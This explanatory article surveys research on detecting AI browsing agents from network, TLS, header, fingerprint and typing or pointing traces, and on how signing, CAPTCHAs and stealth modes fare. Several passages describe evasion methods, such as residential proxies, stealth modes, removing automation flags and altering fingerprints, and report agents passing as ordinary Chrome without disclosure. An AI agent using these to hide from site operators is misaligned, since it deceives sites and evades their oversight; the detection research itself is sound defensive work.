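# Detecting AI agents without their cooperation

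## What does it mean to detect an AI agent without its cooperation?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. For example, when a user asks for the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon, the agent opens a website, reads the page, fills in the form and submits it, often with nobody watching. Other agents write and run code, work through a company's files or, when attackers use them, break into servers. The people who run those websites, networks and servers may want to know when an agent is active on them. They can ask agents to declare themselves, but only some do. Detecting an agent without its cooperation means recognising it from the traces it leaves, without a declaration, signature or log from the agent or its developer.

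### The model, the harness and one turn of the loop

The language model inside an agent takes in text or images and outputs text, so it cannot click on anything itself. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model its tools, passes it observations and executes the actions it picks. The same model can run in many different harnesses, and many harnesses accept more than one model.

One turn of the loop in the flight booking starts when the harness captures the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguishes vision-based agents, which work from screenshots, from agents that read the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements a browser builds from a page's code. Hybrids use both. The harness then sends this observation to the model. In most commercial products the model runs in a data centre, so a burst of encrypted traffic goes out and a reply comes back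 moments later. The reply contains a tool call, in effect "click the field marked Departure". The harness turns the call into a browser command, usually through an automation framework such as Playwright or through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for controlling Chrome from another program. The browser clicks, scripts on the page register the click, and the harness captures the page again.

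Almost every part of this process leaves something for an observer to detect. The agent pauses while the model computes. Its clicks can also look unusual. The bot-detection company Castle found that when the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser took control, the page received clicks with no mouse movement between them. The agent's behavior can also reveal how its harness reads the page. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Agent Are You?* that a vision-based agent may have to scroll down before it can choose a button below the visible part of the page, whereas a DOM-based agent may already have that button in its input.

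### How agents differ from older bots

Websites have dealt with automated visitors for decades. The simplest are scrapers, which fetch a page's raw code and cannot run the scripts in it. More elaborate bots use an automation framework to steer a real browser through clicks and form entries that a programmer specified in advance, and they often fail at anything the programmer did not foresee, such as a CAPTCHA. According to the taxonomy in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), most web agents combine these frameworks with a language model, so they can follow instructions in plain words and adapt to the page in front of them.

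These shared tools make detection harder. An agent built on Playwright leaves Playwright's traces, which show that the browser is automated but not that a model is controlling it. A chatbot service may also use a plain scraper to fetch a web page that a user asks about, in which case the site receives a request with no signs of an agent.

Where an agent runs matters as much for detection as how it works. Some agents run in the cloud, on the developer's machines. Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for a large share of websites, describes these in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. Others run on the user's own computer, in the user's browser and over the home connection, so the network address and much of the browser's appearance are the user's. Comet works this way, and control can pass between the person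 and the assistant within a single visit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper on authorising agents, called it "nearly impossible" to tell the actions of agents that work through a user's interface from the user's own. Experiments on typing and pointing have since made that look too pessimistic, but it still holds for anyone who checks only the address and the browser's name. Cloud agents can also use home addresses. When Castle tested Skyvern, a cloud-based agent, all its requests arrived through American residential and internet-provider addresses.

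### Self-identification and its gap

The oldest form of self-identification is the user-agent string, a line in every web request that names the software sending it. OpenAI's training crawler, for instance, includes the name GPTBot. Site owners can use these names in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site each bot should avoid. Both depend on good faith, since any program can send any name and bots can ignore robots.txt. Published address ranges are harder to fake. A developer lists the network addresses its bots use, and the site checks whether a request with the bot's name comes from one of them. This works for machines in a data centre but not for an agent on somebody's laptop.

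Web Bot Auth replaces the address check with cryptography. The operator of a bot holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its own domain, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, sets out. Each signed request carries three extra headers:

- Signature-Agent gives the domain where the public key is found.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, together with its time limits.
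- Signature holds the signature itself.

The site fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. In August 2025, the developer Simon Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature covered the site's name, the request method, the path and the Signature-Agent header, and it expired after one hour. Someone who copied it could not use it on another site, or on the same site after it expired. The request had the same user-agent string as ordinary Chrome, so a site that ignored the signature headers would have taken the agent for a normal browser.

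The protocol is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working-group document on 1 September 2026, in the version by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Adoption by agents is patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed agents published in February 2026, found only one that signed its requests, ChatGPT Agent. More companies have begun since then:

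| Operator | Signing as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs the requests of ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Signs a subset of requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Meta | Has signed a small share of requests from its personal agent Muse since about 12 October |
| Amazon | Signs by default in its AgentCore cloud browser |

The Amazon entry, the least certain of the four, rests on *Web Bot Auth directory*, a tally by the website-audit vendor Lumar. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises site owners to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well as signatures. Meta did not announce its signatures. Jérôme Segura of the bot-management company DataDome noticed them in traffic, and *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) quotes his conclusion that fingerprinting "is still required for optimal coverage". For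 its crawlers and fetchers, Anthropic offers site owners bot names, robots.txt and a list of IP addresses, and its page on them does not mention signatures. Castle tested four agents around the time of Chrome 138, in mid-2025. Three of them, Comet, Skyvern and the cloud browser Browserbase, sent unsigned requests and did not identify themselves in any other way.

Better standards will not close this gap by themselves, because declaring oneself is voluntary and can lead sites to refuse an agent or alter what it sees. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular websites twice at nearly the same moment, changing only the user-agent string. A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as one with an ordinary Chrome string on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Refusals fell to 0.5% with a Firefox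 string and 5.7% with the name of an unknown bot, so the AI name itself triggered most of them. Proof of identity helps considerably. A genuine Anthropic fetcher, coming from a published address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' unverified copy. These names belong to crawlers and page fetchers, and sites might treat a browsing agent that clicks and types differently. Still, an agent that cannot prove its identity has an incentive not to declare itself, and some developers act on it. The Index counted six agents of 30 that explicitly combine Chrome-like user-agent strings with residential or local addresses, and 21 with no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

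A valid signature shows only that the request came from whoever controls the key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature does not show that a model is choosing the actions.

### Four vantage points

What an observer can learn depends on where the observer stands.

| Vantage point | What an observer there sees | What stays hidden |
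|---|---|---|
| The web page | Address, headers, TLS and browser fingerprints, typing, scrolling, pointing | The user's instruction, the exchange between harness and model |
| The network path | Addresses at both ends, the opening of each encrypted connection, the size and timing of packets | The contents of pages, prompts and replies |
| The computer the agent runs on | Processes, files, commands, outgoing connections | Agents running elsewhere, the computation inside a remote model |
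| The server it attacks | Login attempts, commands, their timing, reactions to decoys | The harness, the model and often the true source address |

A browser fingerprint is the set of browser and device properties that a page can read, such as fonts, screen size and time zone. A TLS fingerprint is a short code that summarises how a client opens an encrypted connection. The client's opening message is unencrypted and lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list vary with the software. JA4 is the common format for the code. Many programs can share one TLS fingerprint, so a match narrows down which software the client might be but doesn't identify it conclusively.

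A website's operator can see an agent's clicks, but the model's work shows up only as pauses. Someone watching the connection between the agent's computer and its model provider can see the encrypted traffic of every model call, but none of the clicks. An administrator of the computer may be able to see both, if the agent runs on that computer and the administrator has installed software to monitor it.

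### Agent, product, model, person

Detecting an AI agent can mean establishing that software using an AI model is acting, rather than a person or a fixed script. It can also mean identifying the product or harness, such as Comet or Skyvern, or the model that drives the harness. A detector that succeeds at one of these may fail at the others. For example, Castle easily recognised Browserbase as automation from leftover Playwright variables and a clock set to universal time, but could not distinguish it from any other Playwright program in the cloud.

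Kang and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three open-source harnesses, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and recorded their visits to a website built for the test. Their classifier told the three apart. Since the model was the same, the differences came from the harnesses. For example, AutoGen sent inconsistent user-agent information, while Browser Use broke the rules for a group of headers that browsers normally fill in themselves. A site owner can use such differences to block a product, but they give no evidence about which model it uses.

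None of these answers identifies the person responsible. Thousands of customers may share one hosted agent, and *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's complaint that sites can't see the user behind the agent and bear the cost when an order is disputed. Signatures don't solve this because they identify only the agent's operator. Castle notes that a signed request from OpenAI's agent might come from a customer finishing a purchase or from somebody guessing passwords.

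### How to read a detector's score

Suppose a website receives 1,000 visits, 100 from agents and 900 from people. A detector flags 108 of them, of which 90 are from agents.

- Precision is the share of flagged visits that are agents: 90 of 108, or 83%.
- Recall is the share of agents that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The F1 score combines the two in a single figure from 0 to 1, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.87.
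- The false positive rate is the share of people, or of ordinary programs, that the detector wrongly flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.

Accuracy, the share of all visits that the detector gets right, is 97% in this example. That makes the detector look better than it is, because one that never flagged anybody would reach 90%. Precision can also mislead, because it falls when agents are rarer among the visitors, even if the detector stays the same.

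Most detectors score each visit and flag those above a threshold, so all of these figures change with the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, because it is the chance that a random agent visit scores higher than a random human one. The example has 90,000 (100 × 900) possible pairs of one agent visit and one human visit. If the agent visit scores higher in 87,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

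The choice of test visits matters even more. In a closed-set test, every agent in the test also appeared in the training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, recorded 1,000 visits from each of seven agents, along with visits from 56 students, then trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the other 20%. Kang and colleagues' classifier identified six agents, along with people and traditional crawlers, with 100% accuracy, but all six agents were also in its training data. An open-set test adds agents that weren't in the training data, as happens on a real website whenever a company launches a new agent.

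Agent-agnostic detection means detection that works on those unfamiliar agents. A high closed-set score, measured only on agents the classifier was trained to recognise, does not show this ability. If the classifier's only possible answers are seven product names and "human", it must give an eighth product one of those labels, and the closest match may well be "human". Its score may also depend on quirks that no other product has. Castle found that Comet adds a button labelled "Stop Comet Assistant" to the page when the assistant takes over. A script that looks for this button recognises Comet at work but would miss every other agent. To show that a detector is agent-agnostic, researchers have to leave whole agents out of the training data, measure recall on those agents, and check in the same test that the detector does not flag people or ordinary scripts.

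## Do website defences and browser fingerprints recognise AI agents?

A website receives information about a visitor in stages. The network address comes first, then the opening message of the encrypted connection, then the HTTP headers, which are short labelled lines the browser sends with each request. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the rest of the browser fingerprint. Agents running in a data centre often stand out early in this sequence, but agents working inside a person's own browser may not stand out until the end. The evidence that they reliably stand out even then is weaker than you would expect from the published accuracy figures.

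Two teams tested this in 2026. Fayolle and colleagues built ten near-identical copies of a website with a large clock and a short form. They left one copy unprotected and put a different defence, or a combination of several, on each of the other nine. Between 28 January and 24 February they sent 12 tools to the sites. Three were scrapers (cURL, wget and Scrapy), three were browser automation frameworks (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer) and six were agents:

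| Agent | Where it ran | Browser | Agent version and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | User's computer | Chrome 144 | 2026.2.2-3, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Claude for Chrome | User's computer, as a browser extension | Chrome 144 | 1.0.40, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Crawl4AI | User's computer | Chromium 145 | 0.8.0, with GPT-4o-mini |
| Browser Use | Both | Chrome 144, Chromium 145 | 0.11, with its developer's own models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
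| ChatGPT Agent | Cloud | Chromium 141 | No version number, with OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent model |
| Skyvern | Cloud | Edge 143 and 144 | 1.0.10, with GPT-5.2 and an "optimised" setting |

An agent succeeded if it submitted the form with the new identifier that the page generated for each visit. Crawl4AI, which mainly extracts text, only had to report the identifier. The researchers launched 1,449 visits and matched 1,383 of them to the network and browser data they had recorded. Only 40 visits were by people, all of them the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers. Developers have since released newer agents and stronger models for them.

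Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven test pages, 30 times each. They published their results in June 2026 and a revised version, with newer models, in November.

### The network address

Commercial reputation services label an IP address by its network, whether that network rents out servers, and any record of abuse. An agent running in the cloud may therefore look different from a person at home. ChatGPT Agent always reached Fayolle and colleagues' sites through Cloudflare's network in the European Union. The reputation service they used, IPLocate, labelled 88% of the agent's addresses as hosting and 14% as abusive.

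Developers of cloud agents can avoid having their addresses labelled as hosting by using residential proxies, which pass traffic through home connections. Skyvern's visits came from 34 networks and those of Browser Use's cloud version from 35. IPLocate labelled at most 2% of their addresses as hosting. Local agents don't need a proxy, since they share the address of whoever runs them. A classifier given only addresses and network names correctly identified the source of 59.6% of visits, where the source was either a particular tool or a person.

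Defences that rely on IP addresses can miss even obvious automation. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode let cURL through, although cURL's default user-agent string contains its name. The researchers think this happened because their university's IP addresses have a good reputation.

### The opening of the encrypted connection

A JA4 code looks like `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd`. The documentation of Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin*, a module for open-source server software, explains the three parts:

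- The first part is readable. Here the client connected over TCP (a q would mean QUIC, a newer transport), used version 1.3 of TLS, named the site it wanted, offered 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions, and listed HTTP/2 as its first choice of web protocol.
- The second part is a hash, a short scrambled summary, of the sorted list of encryption methods.
- The third part is a hash of the sorted list of extensions. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, an article from 2024, adds that it also covers the signature algorithms that the client supports.

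Fayolle and colleagues recorded this code both when they browsed by hand in Chrome and when they ran Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI and the local version of Browser Use. The codes match because JA4 describes the software library that sets up the encrypted connection, and all Chromium-based browsers use the same one, BoringSSL. An agent that drives the user's Chrome therefore opens connections the same way Chrome does. Changing the model or the prompt had no significant effect on the codes.

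One browser can also produce several codes. The researchers' own Chrome produced three, depending on whether it used TCP or QUIC and whether it started a new session or resumed an earlier one. The classifier's accuracy was 45.4% when it used only JA4.

Cloud agents were easier to recognise because each ran in a uniform environment that its developer controlled. ChatGPT Agent offered 28 encryption methods and only 12 extensions on every visit, and the classifier identified it perfectly from those two counts alone. Kang and colleagues saw JA4 codes with the same opening in 39% of the HTTP/2 sessions of OpenAI's agent. In the first version of their paper, they took this as evidence that the agent sometimes ran in Firefox, because they misread the 28 as the number of extensions. It is the number of encryption methods, and Firefox offered 17 in the corresponding connections that Fayolle and colleagues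 recorded, so the trait comes from OpenAI's browser setup rather than from Firefox.

A code that is unique in an experiment may still be common on the web. No other tool among the 12 shared the main code of Browser Use's cloud version, but its two hashes are the ones Cloudflare used in 2024 to illustrate JA4 with Chrome on Linux. A site that blocked this code would also block people whose Chrome still opened connections that way. Skyvern's code may have the same problem. Kang and colleagues singled Skyvern out because it sent 17 extensions where other agents sent 16. According to Fayolle and colleagues, a client adds the seventeenth when it resumes a session, which an ordinary browser can also do.

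### HTTP headers

Headers give the browser's name and version, the preferred language and the reason for each request. Any program can set them to any value, so a site operator learns most from checking whether they agree. Chrome, for example, sends its identity twice, in the user-agent string and in separate headers called client hints. The mismatch in AutoGen's headers was between these two. In Kang and colleagues' June data, the client hints indicated headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window, while the user-agent string mostly named Microsoft's Edge. In the November data, the two conflicted 93% of the time for AutoGen and never for the other five agents.

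Another group, the Sec-Fetch headers, describes how a request came about. When a browser loads an image embedded in a page, it has to report which site the request started from. If an image request has no originating site listed, as though somebody had typed the image's address into the browser, no normal browser produced it. Browser Use broke these rules in every request in the June data.

Headers can also conflict with what a script finds later. Crawl4AI ran Chromium 145 on Linux but sent a user-agent string for Chrome 135 on Windows. The browser's JavaScript interface still gave the true version, so the false user-agent string was itself a reason for suspicion.

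An agent inside a user's browser inherits that browser's headers, so it doesn't need to fake them. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw sent the user-agent string of the Chrome browser they were running in. But when Kang and colleagues tested Claude through Anthropic's computer-use tool, the string indicated headless Chrome. A rule against headless browsers would therefore catch Claude in the computer-use tool but miss Claude for Chrome.

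Kang and colleagues found that the headers arrived in a new order in nearly every page request from all six agents, with 209 different orders in 210 requests from Browser Use. They attribute this to agents rearranging headers as they reason about the task. But a model normally picks clicks and keystrokes and leaves the headers to the browser, which sends them in a fixed order, so the logging software may have caused some of the variation.

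### Properties that scripts read

Scripts on a page can query dozens of browser properties, and websites used them to catch bots long before language models could browse. *FP-CRAWLERS* (Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2020) reports a crawl of the 10,000 most popular websites in December 2018, which found 291 that blocked crawlers, 93 of them using browser fingerprinting. Four companies supplied most of the scripts. The simplest test checked for traces of automation, above all `navigator.webdriver`, a property that a browser sets to "true" when a program controls it. Other tests checked for combinations of properties that no genuine browser has. For example, the built-in function `eval` is 33 characters long when Chrome prints it as text and 37 in Firefox, so a visitor with a Firefox user-agent string and a 33-character `eval` is misreporting its browser.

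The team then sent seven crawlers to 40 of the sites that blocked bots. Six of the crawlers were versions of headless Chrome, each with more alterations than the one before:

| Crawler | Sites that blocked it, on average |
|---|---|
| Headless Chrome with an ordinary user-agent string | 11.8 of 40 (29.5%) |
| The same, with `navigator.webdriver` removed | 3.6 of 40 (9%) |
| The same, with language header, permissions, screen size, media formats and touch support also altered | 1.0 of 40 (2.5%) |

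All the alterations in the last row took fewer than 300 lines of code, so an operator who knew what the scripts tested could get past most of them with little effort. The seventh crawler, the closest predecessor of a local AI agent, was an ordinary Chrome with only the `webdriver` property removed, which left nothing in its fingerprint to detect. Three out of four blocks against it came from sites that used no fingerprinting.

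At least one old sign of automation still appears in AI agents' requests. In 2018, headless Chrome did not send a language header by default, and at least two of the four companies checked for the header. In June 2026, Kang and colleagues found it still missing from nearly all requests by AutoGen, Claude and Gemini.

Cloud agents also provide new clues, because their browsers run on servers with settings that are unusual or never change. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Skyvern reported 32 cores, and the cloud version of Browser Use reported between 2 and 64. Crawl4AI runs locally, but it reported a screen only the size of a browser window (1080 by 600 pixels), and most queries about its permissions, such as camera and location access, failed. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome provided far fewer clues. Both reported the eight cores of the researchers'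 own computers, and Claude for Chrome even carried over cookies from the researchers' browsing.

### Why stealth modes often backfired

Two of the six agents, Crawl4AI and Browser Use, offer modes meant to make them harder to detect. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, these modes often made the agents easier to detect, for different reasons.

Crawl4AI's stealth mode overwrites browser properties and introduces contradictions. It replaced the user-agent string with one for Chrome 95, fifty versions behind the real browser. It also falsely reported that the visitor had arrived from a page on another website, and set the notification permission to "default", which is not a standard state. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which both assess visitors in the background, let Crawl4AI through in its normal mode but stopped it in stealth mode.

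The problem with Browser Use's stealth mode was its network address. The normal cloud version used home connections, but stealth mode connected directly from data centres, and IPLocate labelled 98% of those addresses as both hosting and abusive. The researchers could not tell whether connecting from data centres was deliberate or a setup mistake. The browser itself hardly changed between the two modes, and a classifier that used only browser properties confused them.

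Stealth sometimes helped. Bot Fight Mode, combined with Cloudflare's list of AI crawlers, stopped Crawl4AI in its normal mode but not in either of its two evasion modes.

Vastel and colleagues had found that alterations helped their crawler avoid being blocked, which seems to conflict with Fayolle and colleagues' result. But they had first taken the detection scripts apart, so, unlike an off-the-shelf stealth mode, their crawler altered what those scripts tested and then hid the alterations. They also measured how often existing websites blocked the crawler, whereas Fayolle and colleagues also trained a classifier on examples of each stealth mode. Such a classifier can recognise a stealth mode by any stable oddity, even one that no website yet checks for.

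### CAPTCHAs, proof of work and other barriers

Recognising an agent and stopping it are separate tasks. Most defences on Fayolle and colleagues' sites try to do both at once, by giving the visitor something that a bot should fail:

| Defence | How it works | Agents it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks listed bots to stay away | None |
| User-agent filter | Refuses listed names | None |
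| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visitor without a puzzle | Skyvern; Crawl4AI in both evasion modes; Browser Use in stealth mode |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | Requires the visitor to complete a check on the page | Crawl4AI; Browser Use; Skyvern (timed out); Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 |
| Anubis | Proof of work | None |
| Turnstile | Checks the browser in the background and may add a challenge | ChatGPT Agent; Crawl4AI in stealth mode |
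| Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | Challenge suspicious traffic and block known AI crawlers | Crawl4AI in normal mode; Browser Use in stealth mode |

OpenClaw, with either model, and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 got past every defence, including those on the two sites that combined several. One site used robots.txt, the user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis, and the only other agent to get through was ChatGPT Agent. The other used robots.txt, the filter and Cloudflare's tools. It stopped ChatGPT Agent but let in Skyvern and the local version of Browser Use, among others.

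Anubis, the proof-of-work system, makes the visitor's computer calculate checksums before the page opens. This takes little computing power for one visitor but a lot for a mass scraper. It stopped all three scrapers, which cannot run JavaScript. An agent's browser does the calculation automatically, as a person's does, so proof of work slightly increases the computing power an agent needs but does not identify it as an agent.

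Prosopo was the most effective single defence, and agents often had trouble carrying out the actions it required. Browser Use, for example, could identify the right element on the page and then fail to click it. Some of Prosopo's other successes came from agents refusing to try. Claude for Chrome refused to attempt the CAPTCHA 20 times, citing guidelines against getting around checks for humans, and OpenClaw refused once. The researchers counted these refusals as blocked visits. A model trained without such guidelines might have gone ahead, so the count overstates how well the CAPTCHA works against an uncooperative agent. A second prompt that explicitly allowed outside solvers and bypass techniques did not raise the overall success rate.

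Older picture puzzles also gave mixed results. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested agents against reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha and found that those running in the cloud could often solve image grids and puzzles of simple to medium difficulty. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern got past both systems, which is consistent with their developers' descriptions of built-in CAPTCHA solvers. Manus and BrowserOS often found the puzzle but failed to solve it. Planning skill mattered less than having a specialised solver. In a separate benchmark that *Broken Gates* cites, seven models that accept images solved fewer than 20% of the puzzles in six families. These puzzles required precise positioning, putting several objects in the right order, or counting in a cluttered picture. Newer models will probably solve more of them, and puzzles that are hard for models may also be hard for people.

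### What the near-perfect scores show

The agents that passed every defence still left fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify the source of each visit. After excluding the scrapers, they trained it on 80% of the remaining 1,370 fingerprints and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated the training and testing ten times with different random splits.

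| Data the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS only | 45.4% |
| Address only | 59.6% |
| Address and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser properties only | 93.1% |
| All layers | 99.3% |

The classifier identified every cloud agent from IP address and TLS data alone. Almost all the difficulty lies in identifying local tools, which it confused with one another until it also received browser properties.

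The 99.3% figure is weak evidence that a website can tell a local agent from its user. There were only 40 human visits, so each test contained about eight. Roughly half the human visits came from Firefox, which none of the six agents used. The most common screen size in the human visits was 2560 by 1440 pixels, compared with 1920 by 1080 for OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and the local version of Browser Use. That difference may reflect the monitor rather than who was browsing. The most important comparison, between a person and an agent using the same Chrome on the same machine, rests on about 20 human visits by a few researchers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

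Kang and colleagues' test included more people but had a different weakness. Its seven pages covered five scenarios. Three pages were versions of a newsletter form. The others had a button at the bottom of a scrolling panel, a button that appeared only on hover, a quiz whose buttons had misleading labels in the page's code, and a confirmation that appeared after 1.5 to 3 seconds. The November version tested the three harnesses that shared GPT-5.4-mini, as well as commercial agents with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three companies now offer newer models. For comparison, 30 people went through the same pages on one of the researchers' laptops, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each.

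In each of 30 rounds, the classifier, an ensemble of 200 randomised decision trees, trained on 29 sessions of each kind and then labelled the ones held back. The 100% accuracy came in the November version, with request timing, TLS, headers and behaviour combined. In June, the same combination had reached 97%, while request timing alone had reached 100%. The researchers warn that this timing could change with the task, the network or the model.

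A perfect score on these data shows that the six agents, as configured then and on this task, behaved consistently and differently from one another, but not that they differ from people in general. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 10% of people would still classify 30 people without an error about one time in twenty. This one could also draw on about 180 measurements per session, some of which may have captured accidents of the experiment. In the November data, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs, whereas the human participants were told to complete all seven. Since the measurements included which pages a visitor had opened, the missing page alone could have separated four of the six agents from people. It would not help to identify agents on a real website, where nobody has to visit every page.

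Both tests were closed-set, and Kang and colleagues note that they did not test on unfamiliar versions of the same agents either. Fayolle and colleagues did apply their classifier to visitors who found the sites by themselves between January and May 2026. It found no clear match with any of the six agents, which is plausible because most of that traffic came from search-engine crawlers and security scanners. Because those visitors were bots, the check does not show how often the classifier would mistake people for agents.

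A site that wants to withhold content from agents must also decide quickly. Kang and colleagues measured how well their classifier performed as requests arrived. TLS and headers were the most useful at first, behaviour became useful later, and timing was almost useless until many requests had arrived. After three requests, the average F1 score across the categories was just over 60%, too low to justify refusing visitors outright. They suggest putting a page without sensitive content in front of the protected material, so the site can collect more evidence before deciding what to serve.

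## Do typing, scrolling and mouse movements give agents away?

An agent that works in somebody's own Chrome sends that person's headers and shows that person's fonts, but its harness still has to enter text, scroll and click. In the experiments so far, agents did this so differently from people that classifiers separated them almost perfectly. But these agents mostly made no attempt to move like a person, and the classifiers did much worse on a task that was missing from their training data.

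### What a page can record

A browser notifies the scripts on a page whenever the visitor does something there. Each notification, or event, has a type and a time, usually precise to a millisecond.

| Event | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| keydown, keyup | A key goes down or comes back up |
| paste | Text enters a field from the clipboard |
| input | The content of a field changes, typically once per typed character |
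| change | The visitor leaves a text field after its content has changed |
| scroll, scrollend | The page moves, or stops moving |
| mousemove | The pointer changes position |
| mousedown, mouseup | A mouse button goes down or comes back up |

The keydown and keyup events in the first row give two measures of typing rhythm. The hold latency of a key is the time of its keyup minus the time of its keydown. The inter-key latency is the time of the next keydown minus the time of the previous keyup. If somebody types "AI", pressing A at 0 milliseconds, releasing it at 95 and pressing I at 215, the hold latency of A is 95 milliseconds and the inter-key latency is 120. Fast typists often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the inter-key latency negative.

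A script joins successive mousemove events into a path and measures the path's direction and curvature. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues ended a path at a click or after 250 milliseconds without movement, roughly a human reaction time.

### Why automation leaves traces

A person produces typing, scrolling and mouse events as a by-product of moving their hands. An agent's harness starts from a tool call that already contains the finished text and the field it belongs in, and its developer has little reason to add the movements a person would make to reach the field and type the text.

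Some harnesses therefore paste the text. ChatGPT Agent uses the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+V, even when its browser reports running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet trigger a paste event from code. Claude for Chrome normally writes the whole text into the field at once, so the page registers a change event with no keystrokes before it. Browser Use, Skyvern and the cloud agent Manus send individual keystrokes, but at the speed of a program.

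Pointing is similar. A click command specifies a destination but no route, so the pointer jumps there. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested produced a single mousemove event at the target, immediately before the click. People produced a continuous stream of mousemove events along a curved path.

Scrolling depends more on whether the harness works from the page's code or from screenshots. A harness that uses the code can scroll a button into view in one instant step. Skyvern and Manus did this most clearly, and often stopped at the same positions across visits. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several short bursts, which suggests they worked from screenshots. Browser Use mixed the two styles.

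None of these traces is conclusive by itself. People also paste text, password managers fill in fields without keystrokes, and a phone has no mouse pointer. A detector needs several traces that support the same conclusion.

### The FP-Agent experiment

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks. In the first, visitors booked a flight through a form with text fields, a date picker and drop-down menus. In the second, they searched a shop for keyboards, filtered the results by price and put three in the cart. In the third, they read a forum thread and posted a summary. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

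Each of the seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) made 1,000 visits. The 56 students did each task three times on their own computers, which would make 504 recordings, but the paper reports 546. The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from every recording, and trained classifiers to identify the agent or recognise a person.

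| Features the classifier received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Browser features did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The classifier labelled that fingerprint as Atlas, the agent most often paired with it in the training data. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues caution that this may not hold in practice, since the students used their own machines.

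Using behaviour alone, the classifier made about one mistake in roughly 1,500 test recordings. When it had both kinds of features, the most useful was whether a paste event occurred, followed by the range of curvature in the pointer's path and the typical times for holding a key and moving between keys.

### Typing speed

The table shows how large the differences in typing were. Its last column gives the time to type a 20-character address, which takes 20 key holds and 19 gaps between keys.

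| Visitor | Average inter-key latency | Average hold latency | Time for 20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.56 ms | 0.94 ms | 0.03 s |
| Browser Use | 5.31 ms | 10.19 ms | 0.30 s |
| Skyvern | 9.52 ms | 11.33 ms | 0.41 s |
| Manus | 1.39 ms | 52.92 ms | 1.08 s |
| Students | 120.43 ms | 97.48 ms | 4.24 s |

For Browser Use, the holds add up to 204 milliseconds (20 × 10.19) and the gaps to 101 milliseconds (19 × 5.31), or about 0.3 seconds in all. The average student would need 14 times as long. Atlas is missing from the table because it pressed no keys. ChatGPT Agent and Comet pressed keys only for shortcuts. ChatGPT Agent held its paste shortcut for an average of 67 milliseconds. Comet, on Windows, selected any existing text with Ctrl+A, holding the keys for 3 milliseconds.

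Regularity separates people from agents as clearly as speed does. The standard deviation of the inter-key latency was 79 milliseconds for the students and less than 1 millisecond for each of the four agents in the table. Manus held each key for more than half as long as a person, but its hold latency varied by about half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for the students.

The source code of the two open-source agents explains some of these numbers. Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text directly, then types the rest with a pause of 10 milliseconds between keys, close to the measured 9.52. Browser Use sets a pause of 18 milliseconds and a hold of 1 millisecond. Wang and colleagues think the measured values differ from these because the browser was still processing earlier keystrokes and then handled the waiting events in quick succession. The timings a page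 records therefore depend on both the harness's settings and the load on the computer, so the same agent may have somewhat different latencies on a slower machine. A developer could also change or randomise the pauses in the code.

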